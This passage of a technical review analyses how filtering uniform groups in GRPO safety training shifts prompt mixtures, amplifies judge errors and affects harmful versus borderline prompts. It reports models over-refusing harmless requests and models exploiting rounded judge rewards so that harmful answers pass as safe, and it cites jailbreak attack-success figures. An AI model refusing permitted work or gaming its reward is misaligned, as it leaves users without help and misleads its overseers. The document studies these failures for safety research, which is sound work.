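α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

The table applies these formulas to a harmful prompt with groups of eight.

| Share of safe responses | Factor for safe responses | Factor for unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 50% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 14.7 | 1.00 |

If the model refuses a harmful request only 10% of the time, the average penalty for an unsafe response nearly doubles, while the average reward for a refusal stays the same. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong responses it sampled and makes poor use of the rare right ones. This would be a drawback for harmful prompts, because a model that learns to avoid one unsafe answer may give another.

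The theorem is correct but doesn't establish this conclusion. Dropping uniform groups changes no advantage inside a mixed group. If one rollout in eight is safe, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven unsafe ones has −0.38, whether or not the program discards other groups. These advantages still sum to zero. The average penalty on unsafe responses rises only because the filter removes many whose advantages were zero. Refilling the batch increases the total push towards safe responses and the total push away from unsafe ones by the same factor, which is 1.76 for a prompt with 10% safe responses.

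*DAPO* also gives every token equal weight in the update, which can upset this balance because seven long unsafe answers can outweigh one short refusal. That effect would occur even without dynamic sampling.

Gan and colleagues also tested a remedy that doubles the advantages of correct responses when fewer than half of the responses in a group are correct. Compared with the *DAPO* recipe, this raised average accuracy from 34.6% to 39.6% for the smaller model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for the larger one. Increasing the multiplier from 2 to 2.5 lost most of the gain for the smaller model. The experiment supports giving rare correct answers more weight in mathematics, where a program can check them reliably. On a harmful prompt that the model almost always answers, a rare "safe" verdict may be the judge's mistake, and doubling that response's advantage would then reinforce a harmful answer.

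### Two tests on safety classifiers

Two safety projects have tried dropping uniform groups during training. Both trained classifiers, and each rollout consists of some reasoning followed by a label that marks content as safe or harmful. Neither project therefore measured the effect on a model that has to refuse requests itself.

In *C-Instrument*, Zhang (2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA classifier that had received only supervised training. The reward was 1 for a correct label, with 0.2 deducted for an invalid format. During GRPO training, Zhang dropped every group whose rollouts all agreed, to focus compute on prompts that the classifier still labelled inconsistently. The table shows the classifier's error rates before and after training.

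| Test set | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| ToxicChat (real user messages) | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

The classifier flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones on every set. Zhang interprets this as a shift along the trade-off between the two errors rather than a general improvement in judgement. The study had no comparison run without the filter, so the results do not show whether dropping groups contributed to the shift. If the classifier mislabelled a disguised attack in every rollout, the advantages would have been zero in ordinary GRPO too.

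Zhang also filtered whole categories of prompts. The method arranges prompts in a grid of harm topics and ways of asking, then samples the classifier eight times on unseen prompts from each cell. Once the classifier reliably gets a cell's prompts right, the system stops generating new prompts for that cell but keeps the existing ones to check that performance doesn't slip.

Dynamic sampling had problems in the second project. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state what the user was trying to achieve and then label the prompt. They had 1,275 difficult prompts with human-written intents. The reward was the product of scores for the format, the label, the length of the stated intent and its match with the human version, so a wrong label or an unreadable format reduced the reward to zero.

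In tests of a version of *DAPO*, many groups earned zero on every rollout, so the program repeatedly rejected entire batches. It kept resampling until it reached its generation limit, which ended training early. The model still reached an average F1 score of up to 0.824 on five test sets. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. Ordinary GRPO reached 0.836, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.824 to 0.847. This comparison is weak evidence about dynamic sampling because the difference is small and *DAPO* also changes the loss and the clipping.

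Another experiment by Ferrao and colleagues shows that rewards can be zero for reasons unrelated to safety. They started one GRPO run from a checkpoint that had already learned a shorter output format. The model kept leaving out the required reasoning section and earned almost no reward for several passes through the data, but it eventually reached an F1 of 0.826. A program that required every batch to be filled with mixed groups might have hit its sampling limit during that early phase. A short round of training on the format, or a separate count of format failures, would help a developer recognise the problem.

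### When the judge gives graded scores

A uniform group is easy to detect when every reward is 0 or 1, but many safety judges return a probability or a score instead. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two models with groups of eight responses, using a commercial judge called Jev. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability that the response was harmful.

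A filter that drops only groups with zero reward variance will keep a group of eight good refusals if four score 0.97 and four score 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for a group with four unsafe responses scored 0 and four safe responses scored 1.

A minimum variance solves this problem. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, used one to train models to call software tools, where partly correct calls earn partial credit. They kept a group only if

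Var(r₁, …, r_G) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If a group fell short, they dropped it and could draw some extra responses before testing again. Their experiments compare complete training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

In the example above, the variance is 0.0001. A group of eight with one response scored 0 and seven scored 1 has a variance of 0.109. The threshold can be set anywhere between the two, and it determines how serious a single lapse must be before the model can learn from it. With a threshold of 0.01, the program keeps a group with seven equal scores and one lower score only if the gap is at least 0.30. If seven refusals score 0.99 and a partly harmful answer scores 0.80, the program drops the group. To choose a threshold, a developer could score the same responses several times, or score harmless rewordings of them, and set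 it just above the resulting variance.

Su and colleagues add a second condition that suits graded rewards better than binary ones. It keeps a group only if at least one response, but not every response, has an advantage whose magnitude exceeds a set threshold. In a group split evenly between rewards of 0 and 1, every advantage has a magnitude of 1. A threshold below 1 would therefore reject this group, although it is as informative as a group can be.

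Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would make the test easy again, but it can make the reward easier to exploit. Lee and colleagues tried this by giving full reward whenever the estimated probability of harm was below 0.5. They used a second judge to track harmful responses that Jev had rated safe with high confidence. These responses became more common in both runs with the rounded reward and less common in all eleven runs with the graded reward, significantly so in seven of the eleven. A developer could instead round the scores only to decide which groups to keep, then compute the advantages from the original scores. This would still treat 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite verdicts, so it works best combined with a minimum variance.

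### How judge errors collect in the surviving groups

Requiring a minimum variance filters out groups whose scores differ only slightly, but not groups that are mixed because the judge made an outright mistake. Such groups can be a large share of the mixed groups even if the judge is usually right. In an invented example, a model samples eight responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts. It always refuses 900 of the prompts and refuses the other 100 half the time. The judge recognises every unsafe response but wrongly flags 2% of refusals, at random.

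| Prompts | Number | Chance that the group looks mixed | Groups that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refused | 900 | 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 14.9% | 134 |
| Refused half the time | 100 | 99.2% | 99 |

About 233 groups remain after filtering, and 134 of them (58%) have mixed rewards only because of judge errors. In these groups, one correct refusal usually gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

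Ordinary GRPO has the same problem, because uniform groups contribute nothing to its updates either, but refilling the batch makes the effect larger. To fill a batch with 1,000 mixed groups, dynamic sampling would sample about 4,300 groups and keep roughly 575 because of judge errors. If training then succeeded and the model refused all 1,000 prompts every time, ordinary GRPO would make smaller updates, since only 15% of its groups would still look mixed. Dynamic sampling would keep filling the batch, but only with groups that looked mixed because of judge errors.

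Random errors add noise but mostly cancel out over many updates. Consistent errors do more harm because they can teach the model to reword the affected refusals or to stop refusing.

Measured error rates range widely. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses. At that rate, the example would have 396 mistaken groups out of 495, or 80%. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that Jev never flagged a harmless response in WildGuardTest with high confidence, but confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, or 11.2%. Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 10.9% and 12.4% of harmful responses in a comparable test.

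When a judge misses harmful responses, the errors affect prompts that the model always answers unsafely. If the judge missed 11.2% of harmful responses at random, 61% of all-unsafe groups of eight would look mixed. In a group with one missed response, that response would get a large positive advantage, and GRPO would make the harmful answer more likely. In practice the errors are not random. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev had missed, but about three would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent. If a judge misses every response to a prompt, the program drops the group as all-safe.

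Judges may make even more mistakes when they assess finer qualities. Ferrao and colleagues checked a model that judged whether a stated intent matched the human version. On 100 comparisons, chosen to include many rejections, the model agreed with a domain expert on 74% of accept-or-reject decisions. Two human raters agreed with each other on 80%. In training, such disagreements can give different rewards to rollouts that all have the right label.

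One possible safeguard is to keep a group only if at least two of its responses differ from the rest. In the illustration, this would cut the mistaken groups from 134 to about 9 while keeping 93 of the 99 genuine ones. But it would discard many of the rare failures that safety training needs to correct. For a prompt that the model fails 5% of the time, 83% of the mixed groups contain exactly one failure, so the rule would discard them.

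Checking the odd response again before the update would preserve more of these groups, and it requires few extra checks because most of the doubtful groups contain only one. This works if the second judge makes different mistakes from the first, but Lee and colleagues' results cast doubt on that. They took ten responses that people had labelled harmful but Jev had confidently passed, and gave them to other language-model judges, including some of the strongest available. None of the judges caught more than one. To find missed harm, a developer would therefore need people to read some of the responses, including some from groups that the program dropped as all-safe.

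## How filtering changes the balance of harmful, borderline and reasoning prompts

A developer who trains on several kinds of prompt chooses the proportion of each. A filter that keeps only mixed groups changes those proportions, because some kinds of prompt produce mixed groups more often than others. For safety prompts, this change can affect which requests the model refuses.

### How the proportions shift

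Suppose a developer trains on 80% mathematics problems, 10% harmful prompts and 10% borderline prompts. The program samples 1,000 groups in those proportions, pools them and drops the uniform ones. The rates of mixed groups in the table are invented.

| Prompts | Groups sampled | Share that are mixed | Groups kept | Share of kept groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 800 | 60% | 480 | 92% |
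| Harmful | 100 | 10% | 10 | 2% |
| Borderline | 100 | 30% | 30 | 6% |

Safety prompts made up a fifth of the groups sampled but only 8% of those kept. The developer chose equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts, but the filter kept three borderline prompts for every harmful one. Refilling the batch does not correct this, because the new groups go through the same filter.

In general, if category k supplies a share wₖ of the sampled prompts and a share mₖ of its groups are mixed, its share of the filtered batch is

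qₖ = wₖmₖ / Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ

For two categories a and b, this gives

qₐ / q_b = (wₐ / w_b) × (mₐ / m_b)

The ratio of harmful to borderline prompts therefore depends only on those two categories, however much mathematics the run contains. The same formula applies to profiling if mₖ is the share of category k's prompts that remain after the test.

If the two safety rates are swapped, so that 30% of harmful groups and 10% of borderline groups are mixed, the kept groups include three harmful prompts for every borderline one. A model can raise its reward on harmful prompts by refusing more requests of every kind, and it loses reward for refusing too much only on borderline prompts. This batch therefore pushes the model towards over-refusal.

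When few harmful prompts produce mixed groups, filtering leaves them a small share of the batch. That may be enough if the model already answers most of them safely, but if it answers most of them unsafely, the filter gives the least training to the category where the model performs worst.

Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance in its rewards. It keeps all 1,000 groups, but only the 520 mixed ones have non-zero advantages, in the same proportions of 92%, 2% and 6%. Refilling nearly doubles the number of mixed groups from each category without changing these proportions. Filtering does change the effect of a KL penalty, if the developer uses one, because the penalty applies to all 200 safety prompts in ordinary GRPO but to only 77 in a refilled batch of 1,000 groups.

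The shift can also help correct over-refusal. If a model answers each borderline prompt 99% of the time, only 8% of its groups of eight are mixed. If training on harmful prompts then lowers that pass rate to 90%, 57% of the groups are mixed, so the borderline share of the batch grows as over-refusal appears. But the rate of mixed groups peaks at a pass rate of 50%. If over-refusal keeps growing until the model always refuses, borderline groups become uniform again, and the filter removes the prompts that could have corrected the over-refusal.

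Counting groups can overstate the influence of safety prompts when every token has equal weight in the update, as in DAPO. If mathematics responses average 4,000 tokens and safety responses 500, the 8% of groups that concern safety contribute about 1% of the tokens.

### Filtering within each category

The developer can prevent the shift by giving each category its own quota. The program keeps a separate buffer for each category and refills it until it holds the intended number of mixed groups. For a batch with 800 mathematics groups, 100 harmful ones and 100 borderline ones, it would have to sample on average

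800/0.6 + 100/0.1 + 100/0.3 ≈ 2,667 groups

A pooled filter would need about 1,923 groups, so the quotas require 39% more. More than a third of the groups sampled would be for harmful prompts. The extra computing time would be smaller if safety responses are shorter than mathematics responses.

An option that takes less compute is to keep the pooled batch and multiply each group's contribution by wₖ/qₖ. Each harmful group would then count 5.2 times as much, which would restore the intended balance on average. But the harmful part of the update would still depend on only 19 groups out of 1,000, so it would be noisier, and any mistake the judge made in those groups would also count 5.2 times as much.

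Quotas can also do harm after the model has mastered a category. Suppose the model handles every harmful prompt safely, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, so 15% of the groups look mixed. A pooled filter would put about 29 of these mistaken groups in a batch of 1,000, and a quota would put in 100. A developer therefore needs to limit the sampling for each category. If a category falls short, the developer can leave its places empty or add harder prompts, rather than fill the places with mathematics prompts.

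The effect of quotas also depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. A single quota for all safety prompts would hold their total at 20%, but the ratio of harmful to borderline prompts could still drift from 1:1 to 1:3. Even within a quota for harmful prompts, the filter keeps a larger share of prompts on topics where the model is inconsistent. In Larsen's data, it would keep many requests for copyrighted text and relatively few about self-harm.

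### Fixed shares in Nemotron 3 and Beam

NVIDIA gave each domain a fixed share of every batch when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* does the same in a training stage that combines safety with mathematics, code, search and other tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* says that training on all tasks together helps prevent the model from getting worse at any one of them, because each update reflects the full range of tasks.

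Fixed shares stop profiling from shrinking a domain, but they do not guarantee that the domain's groups will be mixed. NVIDIA's curriculum also selects prompts by pass rate, which may partly make up for this. Two domains with the same target pass rate should produce mixed groups at similar rates if the profiling results are still accurate and each domain has enough prompts near the target.

The AI company Reflection fixed the share of safety prompts but trained separate models for safety and reasoning. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection first trained one model for reasoning and software tasks and another, called the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. It then merged the two by distillation, in which a third model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities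 for each token. Safety prompts therefore shared a reinforcement learning run mainly with tasks such as conversation and instruction following, rather than with the mathematics and code used to train the other model.

Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the training mixture in the alignment teacher's run. There was one harmless safety task for every five harmful ones, so the harmless ones were less than 1% of the mixture. The overall pressure to refuse was weaker than the 1:5 ratio alone would produce, because much of the other 95% rewarded helpful answers. A separate grader also penalised unwarranted refusals in ordinary conversations.

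To remove uninformative prompts, Reflection dropped safety tasks that the supervised checkpoint already handled reliably before the run started. During the run, the trainer also discarded groups whose rewards had reached an extreme. Reflection describes this second filter when discussing knowledge calibration, which trains the model to decline factual questions it can't answer, but those tasks were part of the same run as the safety tasks.

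If the 5% refers to tasks sampled, safety tasks may have supplied a much smaller share of the useful groups. An invented batch of 512 prompts with Beam's proportions would contain about 21 harmful and 4 harmless safety tasks. At the rates of mixed groups in the first example (10% for harmful prompts, 30% for harmless safety prompts and 60% for everything else), these would give 2.1 and 1.3 mixed groups on average, compared with 292 from the other tasks. Safety tasks would supply about 1% of the useful groups, and filtering would change the ratio of harmless to harmful safety prompts from about 1:5 to about 3:5.

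Knowledge calibration made up about 3% of Reflection's mixture, and Reflection's method for selecting those questions could help keep such a small share useful. Reflection sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded any question whose responses all earned the same reward. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by mean reward and drew equally from each band. For questions in the low-reward bands, it also required at least one response in which the model declined to answer. For harmful prompts, the equivalent would be to require at least one safe response.

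Other results from Beam suggest that a component's weight is a poor predictor of how much the model will learn from it. Reflection predicted improvement with a formula in which reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation within groups. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best result the model could reach in several attempts.

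After reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher was 8.3% more likely than the supervised model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and 10.5% less likely to comply with harmless ones. Distillation partly reversed both changes, lowering refusal by 4.4% and raising compliance by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the previous stage, the final model refuses harmful requests about 3.5% more often than the supervised model and complies with harmless ones about 1.6% less often.

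Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of Beam. One would expect a safety mixture with five harmful tasks for every harmless one to shift a model towards refusal, but these figures alone do not show that the ratio caused the shift. Model size also had a large effect. When Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same, over-refusal fell by 48.7%, while the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell by 3.1%. The best ratio may therefore differ between models.

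### Harder harmful prompts at a fixed ratio

Even if the ratio of harmful to borderline prompts stays fixed, the choice of harmful prompts can change how often the model refuses. Gupta and colleagues tested this with the 2,388 harmful prompts that had given mixed results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked the prompts by how often the model had failed, then trained one copy on the hardest half and another on a random half. Each copy was trained to imitate one of the model's own safe responses to each prompt, and prompts in both halves had the same response.

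They trained two more copies on the same harmful prompts, alternating each with a benign prompt that looks like a jailbreak. In the table, attack success is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

| Training data | Attack success | Refusal of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of plain benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
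| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus benign prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus benign prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The benign prompts greatly reduced over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. Among models trained with them, choosing the hardest half lowered attack success by 2.8 percentage points but raised refusal of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks by 19 points. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same trade-off, as choosing the hardest half gave an attack success rate of 3.4% rather than 6.8% and a refusal rate of 66% rather than 52%. On a second set of attacks, training the 8-billion-parameter model on the random half plus benign prompts raised attack success from the original model's 3.2% to 4.4%.

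Gupta and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the hardest prompts push the model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it a finer distinction. Neither half included prompts that the model always passed or always failed, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing those. It shows what can happen when a developer also favours the hardest of the remaining prompts.

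The supervised results apply only partly to GRPO. In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt that the model fails once in 64 tries counts as much as one that it fails half the time. In GRPO, the first prompt gives a mixed group of eight only 12% of the time. Estimates from Gupta and colleagues' counts suggest that about 83% of groups from the hardest half would be mixed, compared with 27% from the easier half, so about three-quarters of all mixed groups would come from the hardest half. Because GRPO favours hard prompts even without deliberate selection, training on a random half would be more like training on the hardest half than it was in the supervised experiment.

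GRPO also samples new responses throughout training. If the model begins to refuse a borderline prompt, some of those refusals will earn low rewards, and training can correct them. Gupta and colleagues fixed their examples in advance, so their training could not correct new refusals as they appeared.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in GRPO

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, varied the prompt mixture in GRPO itself. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 prompts, with groups of eight responses. Harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the mixture, and the rest were ordinary instructions and borderline prompts from OR-Bench.

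As the share of harmful prompts rose, the model resisted attacks better, refused harmless requests more often and reasoned more briefly. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. Including borderline prompts among the harmless ones reduced refusals without making the model less safe, so the kind of harmless prompt matters as well as the number.

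Kim and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning and with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The share of harmful prompts had little effect on how safe the models became under either method. If that holds more widely, GRPO may be more sensitive to the mixture of prompts than supervised experiments suggest. But adding benign prompts made a large difference in Gupta and colleagues' supervised experiment, so how the methods compare probably depends on the responses that the model learns to imitate.

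The rewards in TARS could also change the effective mixture during training. A response to a harmful prompt earns exactly 1 if its highest harm score is below 0.1, so eight safe responses in the correct format all get the same reward. A reward model gives responses to harmless prompts decimal scores, which are seldom identical. As the model becomes safer, more harmful prompts produce groups with identical rewards, while nearly all harmless prompts continue to affect the updates. If a developer filtered out zero-variance prompts, a run that started with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts could end with batches of mostly harmless ones.

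### When answer safety stops improving first

The opposite can happen if harmful prompts have a second reward that still varies when every answer is safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* reports such a case in an experiment that started from the supervised TARS checkpoint and used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, including some borderline ones. To teach the model to explore a harmful interpretation and then return to a safe answer, the experiment gave it two rewards on harmful prompts, one for a safe final answer and another, of up to 0.3, for harmful content in its chain of thought. In the first version, GRPO added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response.

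Answer safety levelled off early, but the reasoning became steadily more harmful and dominated the later updates. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful, and over-refusal increased. The paper attributes this partly to the KL penalty, which limits the model's total change across both kinds of prompt, so change that serves one reward leaves less room for change that serves the other.

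Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small second reward can determine the advantages when every answer gets the same safety score. Suppose eight answers all score 1 for safety, while the reasoning scores 0.05 in four of them and 0.25 in the other four. The advantages are then −1 and +1. A filter based on the total reward keeps this group, but one based only on answer safety drops it.

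The second version of the experiment excluded responses whose answers already had the maximum safety reward. The reasoning then became less harmful over time, although the second reward still favoured harmful reasoning. Harmful reasoning tended to lead to harmful answers, so training the remaining answers to be safer also made the reasoning safer.

The third version calculated separate advantages for the chain of thought and the answer, and updated the model only on responses whose answer advantage was not zero. Answer safety stayed high, and the reasoning became more harmful but did not escalate as it had in the first version. The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.910 for training with the summed rewards and 0.892 for training with answer safety alone. Because the third version introduced the separate advantages and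 the new filter together, these scores do not show how much the filter contributed.

Few developers reward harmful reasoning, but a more common reward term, such as a penalty for long responses, could become the only source of differences in reward in the same way. If all eight responses to a harmful prompt were safe, GRPO would then favour the shortest, which is often a bare refusal.

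## Alternatives to dropping a prompt on which every response gets the same reward

When a model refuses a harmful request in all eight rollouts, dropping the prompt saves computing time and does little harm as long as the model keeps refusing. When the model answers the request in all eight, dropping the prompt removes one of its worst failures from training. For borderline prompts, refusing in all eight is the failure and answering in all eight is the desired behavior. A filter based only on reward variance therefore removes the prompts on which the model most needs correction along with those on which it needs none.

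An experiment in *ThinkSafe* suggests what happens when training leaves out the prompts a model fails on. Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt from Qwen3-8B, kept the prompt only if all five were safe, and fine-tuned the model on one of the five. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so most of the harmful prompts left were ones the model already refused. The average safety error, which is the mean of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after. When the training data also included safe answers to the other harmful prompts, the error fell to 4.5%. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size in GRPO.

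### Why more varied responses did not help

Chen and colleagues designed a method called Beacon for harmful prompts that the model keeps answering. It is meant to address two problems they had seen with ordinary GRPO: half of the groups contained only unsafe responses, and the unsafe responses to difficult prompts grew more varied.

Their second theorem traces the growing variety to the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which together favour the policy π that maximises

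λ_KL Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − (λ_KL + λ_H) Σ π(y) log π(y)

where the sums run over the responses y within the policy's reach, and π_ref is the reference model. The first term grows when the policy prefers responses that the reference model finds likely. The second grows when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Neither term depends on whether a response is safe. The maximum is the flattened copy of the reference model given by the exponent α, and Chen and colleagues prove that its entropy is never lower than the reference model's.

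Removing the entropy bonus would not solve the problem. If λ_H is zero, α is 1 and the best policy is the reference model. The unsafe responses would stop spreading out, but the model would stay as unsafe as the reference.

### Reference answers for harmful prompts

Beacon gives the model a safe answer to imitate for every harmful prompt, while GRPO continues as usual. Chen and colleagues call this safe reference supervision. It adds the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the reference answer:

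J_SRS = (1/T) Σₜ log π(y\*ₜ | q, y\*₍<ₜ₎)

Here q is the prompt, y\* is the reference answer and T is its length in tokens, including the chain of thought and the marker that ends the response. The full objective for a harmful prompt is

J_h = J_GRPO + λ_SRS J_SRS

with λ_SRS set to 1. The added term doesn't depend on any reward, so it still shows the model what to do when all eight responses are unsafe. It also helps when decimal scores differ among eight unsafe responses, where GRPO alone would reinforce the mildest. Beacon applies it to all harmful prompts, so the model also keeps practising refusals that no longer earn it an advantage.

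The reference answers come from *ThinkSafe*. Lee and colleagues told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and answer. They removed unsafe responses with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3. The training examples leave out the instruction, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests without being told to. This requires a model that can still recognise harmful requests, and Yong and Bach found that the reasoning models they tested could.

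### Filtering responses within a group

Beacon also drops some individual responses. It sorts the eight responses by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps in advantage. Chen and colleagues tried keeping 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs on three sizes of Qwen3, and 75% worked best on all three.

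In a group where every response gets the same reward, every gap is zero, so this step adds nothing. In a mixed group, it changes the balance of the update. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and six of the eight responses are unsafe. Each safe response then has an advantage of +1.73 and each unsafe one −0.58. The filter drops two of the unsafe responses, so the remaining advantages add up to about +1.15 instead of zero. If six responses are safe instead, the filter drops two of those and the total is about −1.15. The rarer outcome therefore gets extra weight, which helps when safe responses are rare but also increases the effect of a rare mistake by the judge.

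### Protecting answers to harmless prompts

Imitating refusals can make a model refuse too much, so Beacon rewards responses to harmless prompts differently. A reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score alone. On a harmless one, it is the lower of the safety score and the mean of all three scores. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. On a harmless prompt, a needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty would get 0.6, instead of the 0.9 it would get for safety alone.

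Beacon also adds a KL penalty for harmless prompts only:

J_b = J_GRPO − λ_b D_KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base is the model before safety training, and λ_b is 1. This penalty is meant to keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original ones while its answers to harmful prompts change. But the GRPO objective in these experiments already applies a KL penalty with a weight of 1.0 to every prompt, including harmful ones. If both penalties use the same reference model, harmless prompts have twice the total penalty weight of harmful ones.

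### Beacon's results, and how much the reference answers explain

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon on four models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns give the share of harmful responses, and the fourth gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Average safety error |
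|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05% | 4.47% | 38.35% | 0.40% | 19.57% |
| GRPO | 27.74% | 2.24% | 30.10% | 2.00% | 15.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.24% | 1.89% | 23.24% | 1.60% | 12.49% |
| ThinkSafe (supervised only) | 9.14% | 0.32% | 7.35% | 1.20% | 4.50% |
| Beacon | 3.99% | 0.32% | 2.00% | 1.20% | 1.88% |

Beacon raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 76.1% to 80.6%, compared with 78.1% for GRPO. Human annotators put Beacon's average safety error at 1.94%, close to the automated figure. Beacon had the lowest average error on all four models, although ordinary GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (18.8% versus 20.9%).

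The comparison with GRPO is uneven because Beacon receives reference answers and plain GRPO does not. The third row is a partial check on this difference. Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO closes 3.0 of the 13.6 points between GRPO and Beacon, so by this measure, access to example answers explains about 22% of Beacon's advantage.

That figure is probably too low. ThinkSafe, which trains on the source of Beacon's reference answers without reinforcement learning, closes 11.0 of the 13.6 points, or 81%. Chen and colleagues do not describe the data they used for the supervised stage. If the third row used the same data as ThinkSafe, GRPO undid much of what supervised training had achieved. If it used other data, the row is little evidence about Beacon's references. Either way, a developer could get most of Beacon's improvement on this model with supervised training alone.

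Imitation also takes less time. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues generated the data and trained in about 3 hours, reaching an average safety error of 29.7%. GRPO took 21.3 hours and reached 37.0%, though its reasoning score was slightly higher (45.7% against 44.0%).

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of Beacon to see what each contributed. The last column shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

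| Parts used | Safety error | XSTest refusals | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response filter only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.34% |
| Response filter and references | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.74% |
| All except the response filter | 5.42% | 1.40% | 50.46% |
| All except the references | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.38% |
| All except the separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.80% | 50.32% |
| All except the extra KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.60% | 50.34% |
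| All | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.64% |

Adding references to the response filter doubled the share of safe rollouts but raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. The separate rewards and the extra KL penalty reduced over-refusal to 1.2%.

The references look less essential in the fourth row, where the error is only 4.68% without them. The response filter alone reportedly reduces the error from GRPO's 15.52% to 5.16%, which is surprisingly large for a step that cannot act on uniform groups. The error column also seems to mix two measures. In the second row, over-refusal of 14.4% would by itself add 3.6 points to an average over four benchmarks, but the reported error is only 2.36%. The table is therefore better evidence about over-refusal than about how much each part reduces harmful answers.

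### Why general fixes for zero advantages fell short

Several methods developed outside safety also give uniform groups a non-zero advantage or rescale the rewards. Chen and colleagues tried three of them on Qwen3-8B, and none improved on GRPO's average safety error of 15.52%. NGRPO reached 16.09%, GDPO 16.10% and MDP-GRPO 16.54%. These differences are too small to show that the methods increased the error, but all three did much worse than Beacon.

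NGRPO adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to each group. If eight unsafe responses score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, the mean is 1/9 and each real response gets an advantage of about −0.35. He et al., who add imaginary rewards in a similar way, prove that when all the real responses in a group have the same reward, their advantages have the same sign. The update makes all eight unsafe responses less likely, but the imaginary response has no text, so the model has no safe response to learn from. The probability that the eight responses lose may go to other unsafe ones.

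### Turning rare refusals into training examples

Reference answers can also come from the model's own occasional successes. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages to refuse disguised harmful requests. The first stage was GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests, which the model already refused, and about 800 disguised versions that it had answered. The reward was

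R = 0 if the model complied
R = 0.55 + 0.45 Q if it refused

where Q, between 0 and 1, is the quality of the refusal. A judge model's rating of the refusal makes up 70% of Q, and its rating of how well the response redirects the user to something safe and constructive makes up the other 30%.

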